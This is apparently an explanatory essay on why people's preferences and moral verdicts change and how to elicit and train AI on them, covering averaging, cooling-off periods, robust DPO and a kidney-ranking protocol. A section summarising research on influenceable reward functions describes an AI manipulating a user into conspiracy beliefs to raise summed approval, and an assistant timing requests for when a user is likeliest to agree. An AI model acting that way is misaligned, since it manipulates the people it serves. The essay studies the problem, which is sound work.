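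Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong apply the argument to several parts of moral philosophy. Philosophers who use reflective equilibrium adjust their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit, but no principle can fit opposite judgments about the same case. Intuitionists hold that some moral judgments are justified without supporting argument, often because a reliable process produced them, but a process that gives opposite judgments on different days for no good reason is not reliable. In applied ethics, a doctor who has one ventilator and several patients could hardly trust a judgment that would probably change within days.

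Reversed verdicts put a lower limit on how often people are wrong. In one study, 14% of people reversed their verdict on an average dilemma within about a week. Each reversal contains at least one wrong verdict, so at least 7% of the verdicts in the two rounds were wrong. For the gas dilemma, where 20% reversed, the minimum is 10%. These minimums are compatible with people being right at least 90% of the time, but the actual error rates could be higher. Stability doesn't show that a judgment is correct, because people who never change their answers may be wrong every time.

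We could combine a person's changing answers, much as scientists average noisy measurements, but this improves accuracy only if each answer is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose Ruth has a 60% chance of being right each time she considers a dilemma, and her errors are independent. The majority verdict from 11 attempts would be right about 75% of the time. If her chance of being right were 40%, the majority would be right only about 25% of the time. The fact that her answers change doesn't show whether she is right more or less than half the time.

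Reflective equilibrium can also handle unstable judgments better than the argument allows. Philosophers who use it expect to revise some judgments, and a principle that explains many stable verdicts can help to decide an unstable one. Excluding hesitant judgments from the start, as Rawls's conditions would, helps less than it might seem. People who reversed their verdicts moved by more than half the scale on average, so at least one of their two answers was usually firm. Hard cases are also the ones philosophers most need when choosing between theories that agree on the easy ones.

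The first premise is also open to challenge. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong assume that moral judgments can be correct or incorrect, in a sense that even some philosophers who reject moral facts would accept. A relativist could say that each of Ruth's judgments was true relative to her outlook at the time. A more modest reply applies to near-ties. If two kidney patients have equally strong claims, choosing one on Monday and the other on Thursday may involve no error, because either choice was permissible. This reply doesn't work for someone who says a bystander definitely should push the switch and later says the bystander definitely should not.

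Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong discuss three further replies. The first is that changes made for good reasons would be harmless, but they found little sign that most changes were made for good reasons. The second is that nearly half of the participants never reversed a verdict, which may be stable enough for some purposes. They answer that judgments must be more reliable when mistakes are more serious, as an aeroplane has to be more reliable than a skateboard, and that mistakes about life and death are very serious. The third is that professional philosophers might be more consistent than the public. Nobody has tested this directly, though some studies have found that morally irrelevant influences, such as the order of the cases, affect philosophers too.

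The argument gives people a good reason to be less confident about particular hard cases, but not to distrust moral judgment as a whole. On the easiest pairs of kidney patients, people gave their usual answer about 94% of the time on average in one study and 99% in the other. If Ruth knows she has reversed her verdict on a case, she knows more about that case than someone who has considered it only once.

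### When an AI can change the answers

So far, the assistant has only recorded Ruth's answers, but an assistant that talks to her every day may also change them, which makes every rule for choosing between them riskier. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem with a mathematical model. At each step the AI takes an action, and the person evaluates it from her current "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The action may change that state, and so change how she evaluates later actions.

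In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes them at first and values being shown one at −100. This turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further one at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0 and the AI adds up Bob's evaluations as he makes them, showing him three in a row gives

−100 + 100 + 100 = +100

That beats doing nothing for three steps, so the AI converts him. Each evaluation is sincere, and Bob is pleased with the result, but he would have objected beforehand.

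An AI that sticks to Bob's original preferences avoids this outcome, but if it had first met Bob when he was already a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one, and would convert him back if he began to change his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this "lock-in". In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that serves his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him miserable.

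Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI could have. Most of the rules for Ruth's two answers have a counterpart among them.

| Whose evaluation the AI serves | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The AI gains by making her easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | Any influence that wins her approval in the end pays off |
| The person's at the start | Early preferences become locked in, even if they make her miserable |
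| The one she would have had without the AI | The AI can't help her to improve on it, and may still influence her badly |
| The person's at each moment, as long as the AI doesn't alter how her preferences develop | Often only inaction qualifies |
| The person's now, ignoring later effects | The AI may offer clickbait, and is less capable |
| One privileged standpoint, such as an ideal self | Somebody has to choose the standpoint |
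| Every standpoint she could have, each of which must prefer the result to inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

The last objective, like Bernheim and Rangel's rule, requires agreement among all of a person's possible standpoints, and both give little guidance when those standpoints conflict. Carroll and colleagues find that all eight objectives either encourage unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. They doubt there is a simple solution, but they point out that people manage to help one another acceptably without such a theory.

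The examples are deliberately simple and their numbers were chosen to make a point, so they show which incentives are possible, not how often real systems act on them. The mathematics also doesn't separate good influence from bad. Most people would approve of an AI introducing a reluctant reader to novels, yet the numbers could be the same as in Bob's case.

An AI assistant that earns a reward whenever Ruth approves a plan could learn to ask her at the hour she is most likely to say yes, which would be easier than changing her values. Time of day has small effects on average, so the assistant would gain little from this with most people, but one that knew a person well could exploit that person's particular habits.

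Later researchers have started to move away from preference satisfaction as the goal. Tan Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argued in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that an AI should follow standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects could agree on. Kanwal and Tran propose that developers regulate how an AI influences people's preferences over time. They want those preferences to stay coherent, grounded in good evidence and protected from manipulation, and they want people to endorse the changes on reflection. This handles Bob's case better than any rule based only on whether he is satisfied. But relying on reflection brings back Sobel and Rosati's problem, because a converted Bob might reflect carefully and endorse his conversion.

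### Extrapolated wishes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed the most ambitious version of the reflection rule in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He argued that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be, but only where these extrapolated wishes agreed.

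In Ruth's case, the AI would predict what she would conclude after learning everything relevant and thinking it over for as long as she liked. If every reasonable way of continuing her thinking led to acceptance, her tired refusal would not matter. If some led to acceptance and others to refusal, the AI would have no extrapolated wish to follow. Requiring agreement therefore partly answers Sobel and Rosati, but it creates more cases in which the AI can't act. Carroll and colleagues class the proposal as a privileged standpoint, and it shares that group's weakness, since somebody has to decide which kinds of learning and thinking count as improvements.

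People may be more willing to defer to reflection than their firm moral opinions suggest. An online survey asked roughly 1,000 Americans whether good social policy would come from each of seven sources, including democracy, thinking for a long time, and debate between well-intentioned experts. It also asked them to imagine a much wiser future society in which each source led to the opposite of their own view on abortion. On average, people still leaned towards accepting the result for every source except the agreement of their friends and family.

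This evidence is modest because the sample wasn't representative, people tend to agree with statements in surveys, and most participants expected the processes to move towards their own views. The questions were also about policy for a whole society. Someone who would accept the result of a long national debate might still object if an assistant overruled her on the grounds that she would later agree.

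### What AI developers want their models to do

Companies that build AI assistants have to give them some guidance on these questions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic's published guidelines for its Claude models, distinguishes a user's immediate desires from the final goals behind them. It also asks Claude to respect the user's autonomy and to give weight to her long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. It applies a reflection test to one issue, reliance on Claude, which it treats as acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection.

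OpenAI revised its guidelines, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. One of the new version's five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new subsection covers how earlier conversations and memories should inform a model's view of what someone wants. An assistant with a memory would therefore have grounds to treat Ruth's morning acceptance as relevant when she refuses at night.

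Guidelines of this kind leave much to the model's judgment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so help little with difficult cases. Publishing a guideline also doesn't guarantee that models will follow it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

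Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to ask when a request is really ambiguous, but they also list unnecessary check-ins among the faults of an overcautious assistant. For a routine errand, the assistant should probably follow Ruth's latest instruction. But a refusal that affects a sick friend for six months justifies one question. The assistant could remind Ruth that she accepted that morning and offer to hold the reply overnight. If she still wants to refuse, respect for her autonomy favours sending the refusal, even if the assistant expects her to regret it.

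## How can preferences be elicited so that the moment matters less?

The simplest way to find out what Ruth thinks on most days is to ask her on several of them and average her answers. Waiting before acting, asking for her reasons and asking how sure she is can each reveal something the average leaves out. Developers can also train an AI to allow for changing answers, but this only works well if they are right about why the answers change.

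### Asking again and averaging

The Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910, predicts how much averaging helps. If one snapshot has reliability r, then

reliability of k snapshots = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

For a single sacrificial dilemma, r was 0.66. Averaging three snapshots would give a reliability of 1.98 ÷ 2.32, or 0.85. Two snapshots would give 0.80, five 0.91 and ten 0.95, so most of the benefit comes from the first few. In the earlier example of an AI that searches for the best option, averaging three snapshots instead of using one would raise the AI's share of the possible gain from 81% to 92%.

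The formula assumes that the errors in different snapshots are unrelated. If Ruth answers three times on one tired evening, the noise partly cancels but the tiredness affects all three answers. The table uses the earlier example, in which lasting positions had a variance of 60, state effects 15 and noise 25.

| When people answer | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 60 ÷ (60 + 15 + 25) | 0.60 |
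| Three times in one sitting | 60 ÷ (60 + 15 + 8.3) | 0.72 |
| Any number of times in one sitting | at most 60 ÷ (60 + 15) | 0.80 |
| Once in each of three unrelated states | 60 ÷ (60 + 5 + 8.3) | 0.82 |

Three answers given in different states are therefore more useful than any number given in the same state. The sessions need to differ in hour and in how rested Ruth is, not only in date, because she would be in the same state on three Thursday nights after a late shift.

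Repeating a question helps least when someone is almost evenly split between two answers. If Ruth gives her usual answer 86% of the time, the majority of three independent answers will match it 95% of the time, but if she gives it 52% of the time, the majority will match it only 53% of the time. Averaging also misleads when she has changed her mind for a reason, because it mixes her new view with one she no longer holds.

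### The crowd within

Psychologists have tested averaging on questions of fact, where they can measure whether it improves accuracy. In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. Averaging reduced the squared error of the first guess by about 8% when the second guess came immediately and by about 18% when it came three weeks later.

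*Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) repeated the experiment with 611 students and a plan registered in advance. Averaging the two guesses helped again, but the benefit of the delay was less clear. The average had 8% less error than the first guess without a delay and 10% less with one, which was not a significant difference. The delay did make a significant difference when the average was compared with the second guess.

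Asking someone else usually helps more than asking the same person again. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, asked 101 students to date 40 historical events. Averaging two guesses from the same student reduced the error by 0.3%. The reduction was 4.1% when students had to imagine that their first guess was wrong and think of reasons why before guessing again, though about a quarter of them became less accurate. Averaging one student's guess with another's reduced the error by 7.1%.

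The advantage of imagining oneself wrong may depend on how researchers measure accuracy. White and Antonakis (2013), in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement*, reanalysed the data with a different measure and found no difference between the two groups. Students who were simply asked again often repeated their first guess, in which case averaging the two guesses changed nothing. Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, accept that the result depends on the measure but see no reason to remove the effect of repeated guesses, since the technique is meant to make people think again.

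The largest test of averaging one person's repeated guesses comes from a Dutch casino chain that offered €100,000 for guessing how many objects were in a giant champagne glass. In *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) analysed 1.2 million guesses from three such contests. They estimated that averaging an unlimited number of guesses from one person would be about as accurate as averaging one guess each from 1.6 to 2.1 people.

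The limit arises because each person tends to repeat the same mistake. Setting aside improvement with practice, the variance of these personal biases was about twice that of the random noise. If the biases have a variance of 2 and the noise 1, averaging any number of one person's guesses leaves an error variance of at least 2. Averaging one guess from each of two people reduces it to (2 + 1) ÷ 2, or 1.5.

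Averaging a player's two guesses reduced the error by 16% to 18% when the player entered both at once and by about 30% when the player entered them more than five weeks apart. Players chose when to guess and could talk to one another in between, so the delay may not explain all of the difference. Part of the similarity between a player's guesses faded with time, halving about every eight days. If preferences behave similarly, answers from consecutive days are less independent than the formula assumes.

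For a preference, however, the assistant wants to learn how Ruth's answers differ from everyone else's, and averaging them with a stranger's would remove some of that difference. Van Dolder and van den Assem suggest that averaging one person's repeated answers is useful for strictly personal matters. If Ruth's question has a correct answer, as many moral questions may, other people's answers can help correct a mistake that she would repeat every day.

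Averaging can also fail on questions of fact. In a large reader survey in Astral Codex Ten's *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)*, people's first guesses at a distance were off by 918 km on average, and averaging each person's two guesses only reduced the error to 916 km. Behavioral Scientist's *Tap into the Wisdom of Your ‘Inner Crowd’* reports that when the truth was near the end of the scale, people became less accurate if they imagined the view of someone they disagree with. For example, about 95% of American adults own a mobile phone, so a deliberately different second guess is likely to be far too low.

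### Waiting before acting

A cooling-off period gives a temporary state time to pass. Economists have tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other player refuses. Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel reported in 2011 that fewer than 20% of players accepted low offers straight away, but 60% to 80% accepted them after a wait of about ten minutes. Jörg Oechssler, Andreas Roider and Patrick Schmitz reported in 2015 that a 24-hour wait made refusals less common when players competed for large lottery prizes, but not when they played for ordinary sums of cash.

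Waiting can also change behaviour that has serious consequences. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin estimated in 2017 that waiting periods for buying handguns reduced gun homicides in the United States by about 17%. A waiting period could prevent a homicide by keeping a gun out of reach while someone is angry, even if that person's survey answers would have stayed the same throughout.

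None of these studies shows that the later answer is better. A player who turns down an unfair offer may be angry, or may think that unfairness deserves a penalty. Waiting is most useful when the first answer came in an unusual state and the delay harms nobody. It achieves little if the second answer comes at the end of another exhausting day.

Asking people to confirm a choice immediately is a poor substitute for asking them again later. In their second kidney study, Boerstler and colleagues showed participants a message naming the patient they were about to choose and had them click to continue or go back. Participants went back in fewer than 2% of trials, and they still departed from their usual choice 12% to 14% of the time on the controversial pairs. The message could catch a misclick, but someone who wavers between two patients will normally still favour the same one a second later.

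*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found much more inconsistency than the kidney study. When people repeated their comparisons after three days, with their earlier choices hidden, they did not prefer the same answer as before in 32% of cases. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the result suggests that people should be asked to confirm their preferences on another day, without seeing their earlier answers.

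### Asking for reasons

Ruth's reasons might show whether she changed her mind on Tuesday or has wavered all along, which an average of her answers cannot show. If she says that her friend on dialysis told her how exhausting the treatment is, the assistant has reason to give her later answers more weight. But if she says that both patients seemed equally deserving, it has little reason to favor them.

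Keswani and colleagues also recommend collecting reasons. They asked people who had completed all five sessions to rank the patients' details by importance and describe how they had decided. But they collected these accounts only once, at the end, so the study doesn't show whether reasons can distinguish a reasoned change from noise.

People can also give convincing reasons for views they never expressed. In an experiment published in 2012, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg used a questionnaire that secretly reversed some of the moral opinions people had marked. The researchers discussed two reversed answers with each participant, and 69% missed at least one reversal. Participants often argued fluently for the opposite of what they had marked minutes earlier.

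Ruth should therefore give her reason each time she answers, before she sees her previous answer. Otherwise she may invent a story to explain any difference between the two. Specific reasons are more useful than general ones like "fairness matters most," which could support either choice. With specific reasons, the assistant can check whether she learned something new between the two sessions.

### Asking how sure people are

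Letting people report near-ties is a simple way to find them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gave people five options, ranging from "much better" for one answer to "about the same" for both. Strong preferences were more stable than slight ones, although the comparison was small.

A fine-grained scale doesn't by itself measure confidence. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who gave an AI's neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model a precise-looking score of 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Response time is also only a weak clue to whether a single answer reflects someone's usual choice. On the controversial kidney pairs, the median time was eight seconds when people departed from their usual choice and six when they kept to it.

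A system that detects a near tie between two options can treat them as tied. For the hospital with a thousand similar decisions, it could draw lots between the two types of patient instead of giving every kidney to the type Ruth happened to favour on one day.

Asking people how confident they are will not identify every unstable answer. People who reversed their verdict on a sacrificial dilemma moved by half the scale on average, so many of them must have felt sure at least once. An answer of "about the same" may also mean that Ruth hasn't thought about the question, in which case she needs more information rather than a lottery.

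### Training an AI on answers that change

Developers who already have a set of changing answers can adjust how an AI learns from them. Each adjustment assumes a particular cause.

| Method | Assumed cause of changed answers | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-robust training | Random errors at a steady rate | The AI discounts real changes of mind, and any shift that raters share remains |
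| More weight on recent answers | Lasting changes in what people want | The AI follows the latest mood |
| Asking again on a schedule | Occasional lasting changes | The AI gains little between changes, and people tire of answering |

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, developed a noise-robust version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. They assume that each recorded choice has a probability ε of being the reverse of the true one. In ordinary training, the model receives a penalty, or loss, when it gives a low probability to the recorded choice. The robust version uses

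corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded choice − ε × loss for the opposite choice] ÷ (1 − 2ε)

If ε is 0.2, the corrected loss is 1.33 times the first loss minus 0.33 times the second. It may be far off for any one choice, but over many choices the errors cancel, and its average equals the average loss on error-free data.

The correction multiplies the theoretical limit on the model's error by 1 ÷ (1 − 2ε), or 1.67 when ε is 0.2. Because that limit shrinks with the square root of the number of choices, developers would need about 2.8 times as many choices to offset the increase.

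The method needs a value for ε, which developers could estimate by asking some questions twice. If choices flip independently, an ε of 0.2 would make the two answers differ 32% of the time. But the estimate would be too high if many pairs were nearly tied, because under the Bradley-Terry model, answers to those pairs vary even without flips. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning ε by how well the trained model predicts held-out data. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that widely used training datasets rarely contain the same person's answers to a repeated question.

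*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) allows for uncertainty about how likely people are to prefer each answer, rather than assuming one rate of error, and trains the model to do well even if the recorded preferences are somewhat misleading. The method performed better with noisy preferences than earlier versions of DPO. However, if tired raters all lean towards shorter answers, their ratings will agree with one another and may not look noisy.

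Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, assume that preferences really change. Their method multiplies an answer's weight by γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each time step after it was given. With γ = 0.95, an answer loses about half its weight in 14 steps. In simulations where preferences changed suddenly, the method was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than methods that ignore time. When preferences stayed the same, it did as well as ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO).

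That second result came from a dataset with 10,000 choices and may not hold for one person. Discounting old answers loses information. Over a long record with one answer per step, the weighted average is only as precise as an ordinary average of (1 + γ) ÷ (1 − γ) answers, which is 39 when γ is 0.95 and fewer than six when γ is 0.7. At 0.7, Ruth's latest answer would have 30% of the total weight, even if she gave it at midnight after a bad day.

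More recent work has the same weakness. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), which concerns people adapting to robots, found that weighting recent observations reduces errors caused by change but can't remove those caused by noisy measurement. *PREFER* (2026) updates a user's profile after each interaction and, in a simulation, followed a gradual change in preferences with a delay.

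*PEARL* (2026) tests an AI that explores more while users are changing and then uses what it has learned. In one simulation, 75% of users changed their preferences over the first three rounds of training and then kept the new ones. By the tenth round, the AI scored 3.6 points higher than one that did not explore. The researchers call endless steady drift unrealistic, which seems fair for changes of mind. But tiredness comes and goes, so an AI built for one-off changes might relearn Ruth's evening preferences every night. None of these simulations tested whether a method can tell a passing state from a lasting change.

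Asking again on a schedule avoids relying on old answers, but people stop replying. Only 29 of the 82 people whom Boerstler and colleagues recruited for their second study answered all 600 questions. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks in Keswani and colleagues' study, 132 completed all five sessions. Models of the least stable people lost accuracy only slowly after training, so asking every few days would mainly average out noise. To catch real changes of mind, it makes more sense to ask after an event that might have caused one.

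### A protocol for one high-stakes question

Suppose a hospital plans to use an AI to help rank kidney patients, and Ruth must set the rule for whether a patient who would gain ten more years of life goes ahead of one who has waited four years longer. The AI will apply her answer to many patients, so it is worth asking her in several short sessions. Nobody has tested the following protocol as a whole, and its exact numbers are a matter of judgment.

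Ruth answers in four sessions, a week apart. The first and last are in the morning and the middle two late in the evening. With this order, a steady change over the three weeks affects the morning and evening averages equally, so the AI won't mistake it for an effect of time of day. At least one session should follow a bad night or a hard day, if one occurs naturally.

In each session, she answers the question twice, with other questions in between and the patients in a different order. She answers on the scale from −50 (strongly for the longer wait) to +50 (strongly for more years of life). With the variances in the earlier example, eight answers spread over four unrelated states would have a reliability of 0.90, compared with 0.77 for eight answers in one sitting.

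The AI also records the hour, how long she slept, when she last ate, her mood and how tired she feels. Before she sees any earlier answer, she says how sure she is, gives her main reason and mentions anything relevant she has learned since last time. The AI doesn't discard an answer because she was tired.

The AI then averages each session's two answers, and averages the four session scores. It calculates the standard error, which is the standard deviation of those four scores divided by the square root of four. It may act on the average only if

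- the average is more than three standard errors from zero
- her morning and evening averages favour the same side
- she has reported no new information or argument that changed her view.

The first condition is strict because four sessions give only a rough idea of how much she varies. The table shows three possible results.

| Day 1, morning | Day 8, evening | Day 15, evening | Day 22, morning | Average | Three standard errors | Result |
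|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +18 | +6 | +10 | +22 | +14 | 11 | Act |
| +18 | −6 | −2 | +22 | +8 | 21 | Ask |
| −12 | −8 | +20 | +24 | +6 | 28 | Ask |

In the first case, Ruth is less enthusiastic in the evening but always favours more years of life. The AI should show her a summary on another day, ask her to confirm it and then apply the rule. It should ask again after a year, or sooner if something happens that could change her mind.

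In the second case, she favours patients who would gain more years of life when she answers in the morning, and patients who have waited longer when she answers in the evening. The AI should show her both sets of answers with her reasons and ask which she wants to stand by. If she still can't choose, the hospital could draw lots between patients who differ in this way.

In the third case, her morning and evening averages are both +6, so the hour doesn't explain the change. According to her notes, on day 10 she spoke to her friend who is on dialysis. The average of +6 describes neither her old view nor her new one. The AI should ask whether the conversation changed her mind and, if so, set aside the first two sessions and schedule two more.

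If a kidney becomes available before Ruth has finished, the hospital's doctors should decide, as they would have without the AI. The AI should not guess from the answers it has so far.
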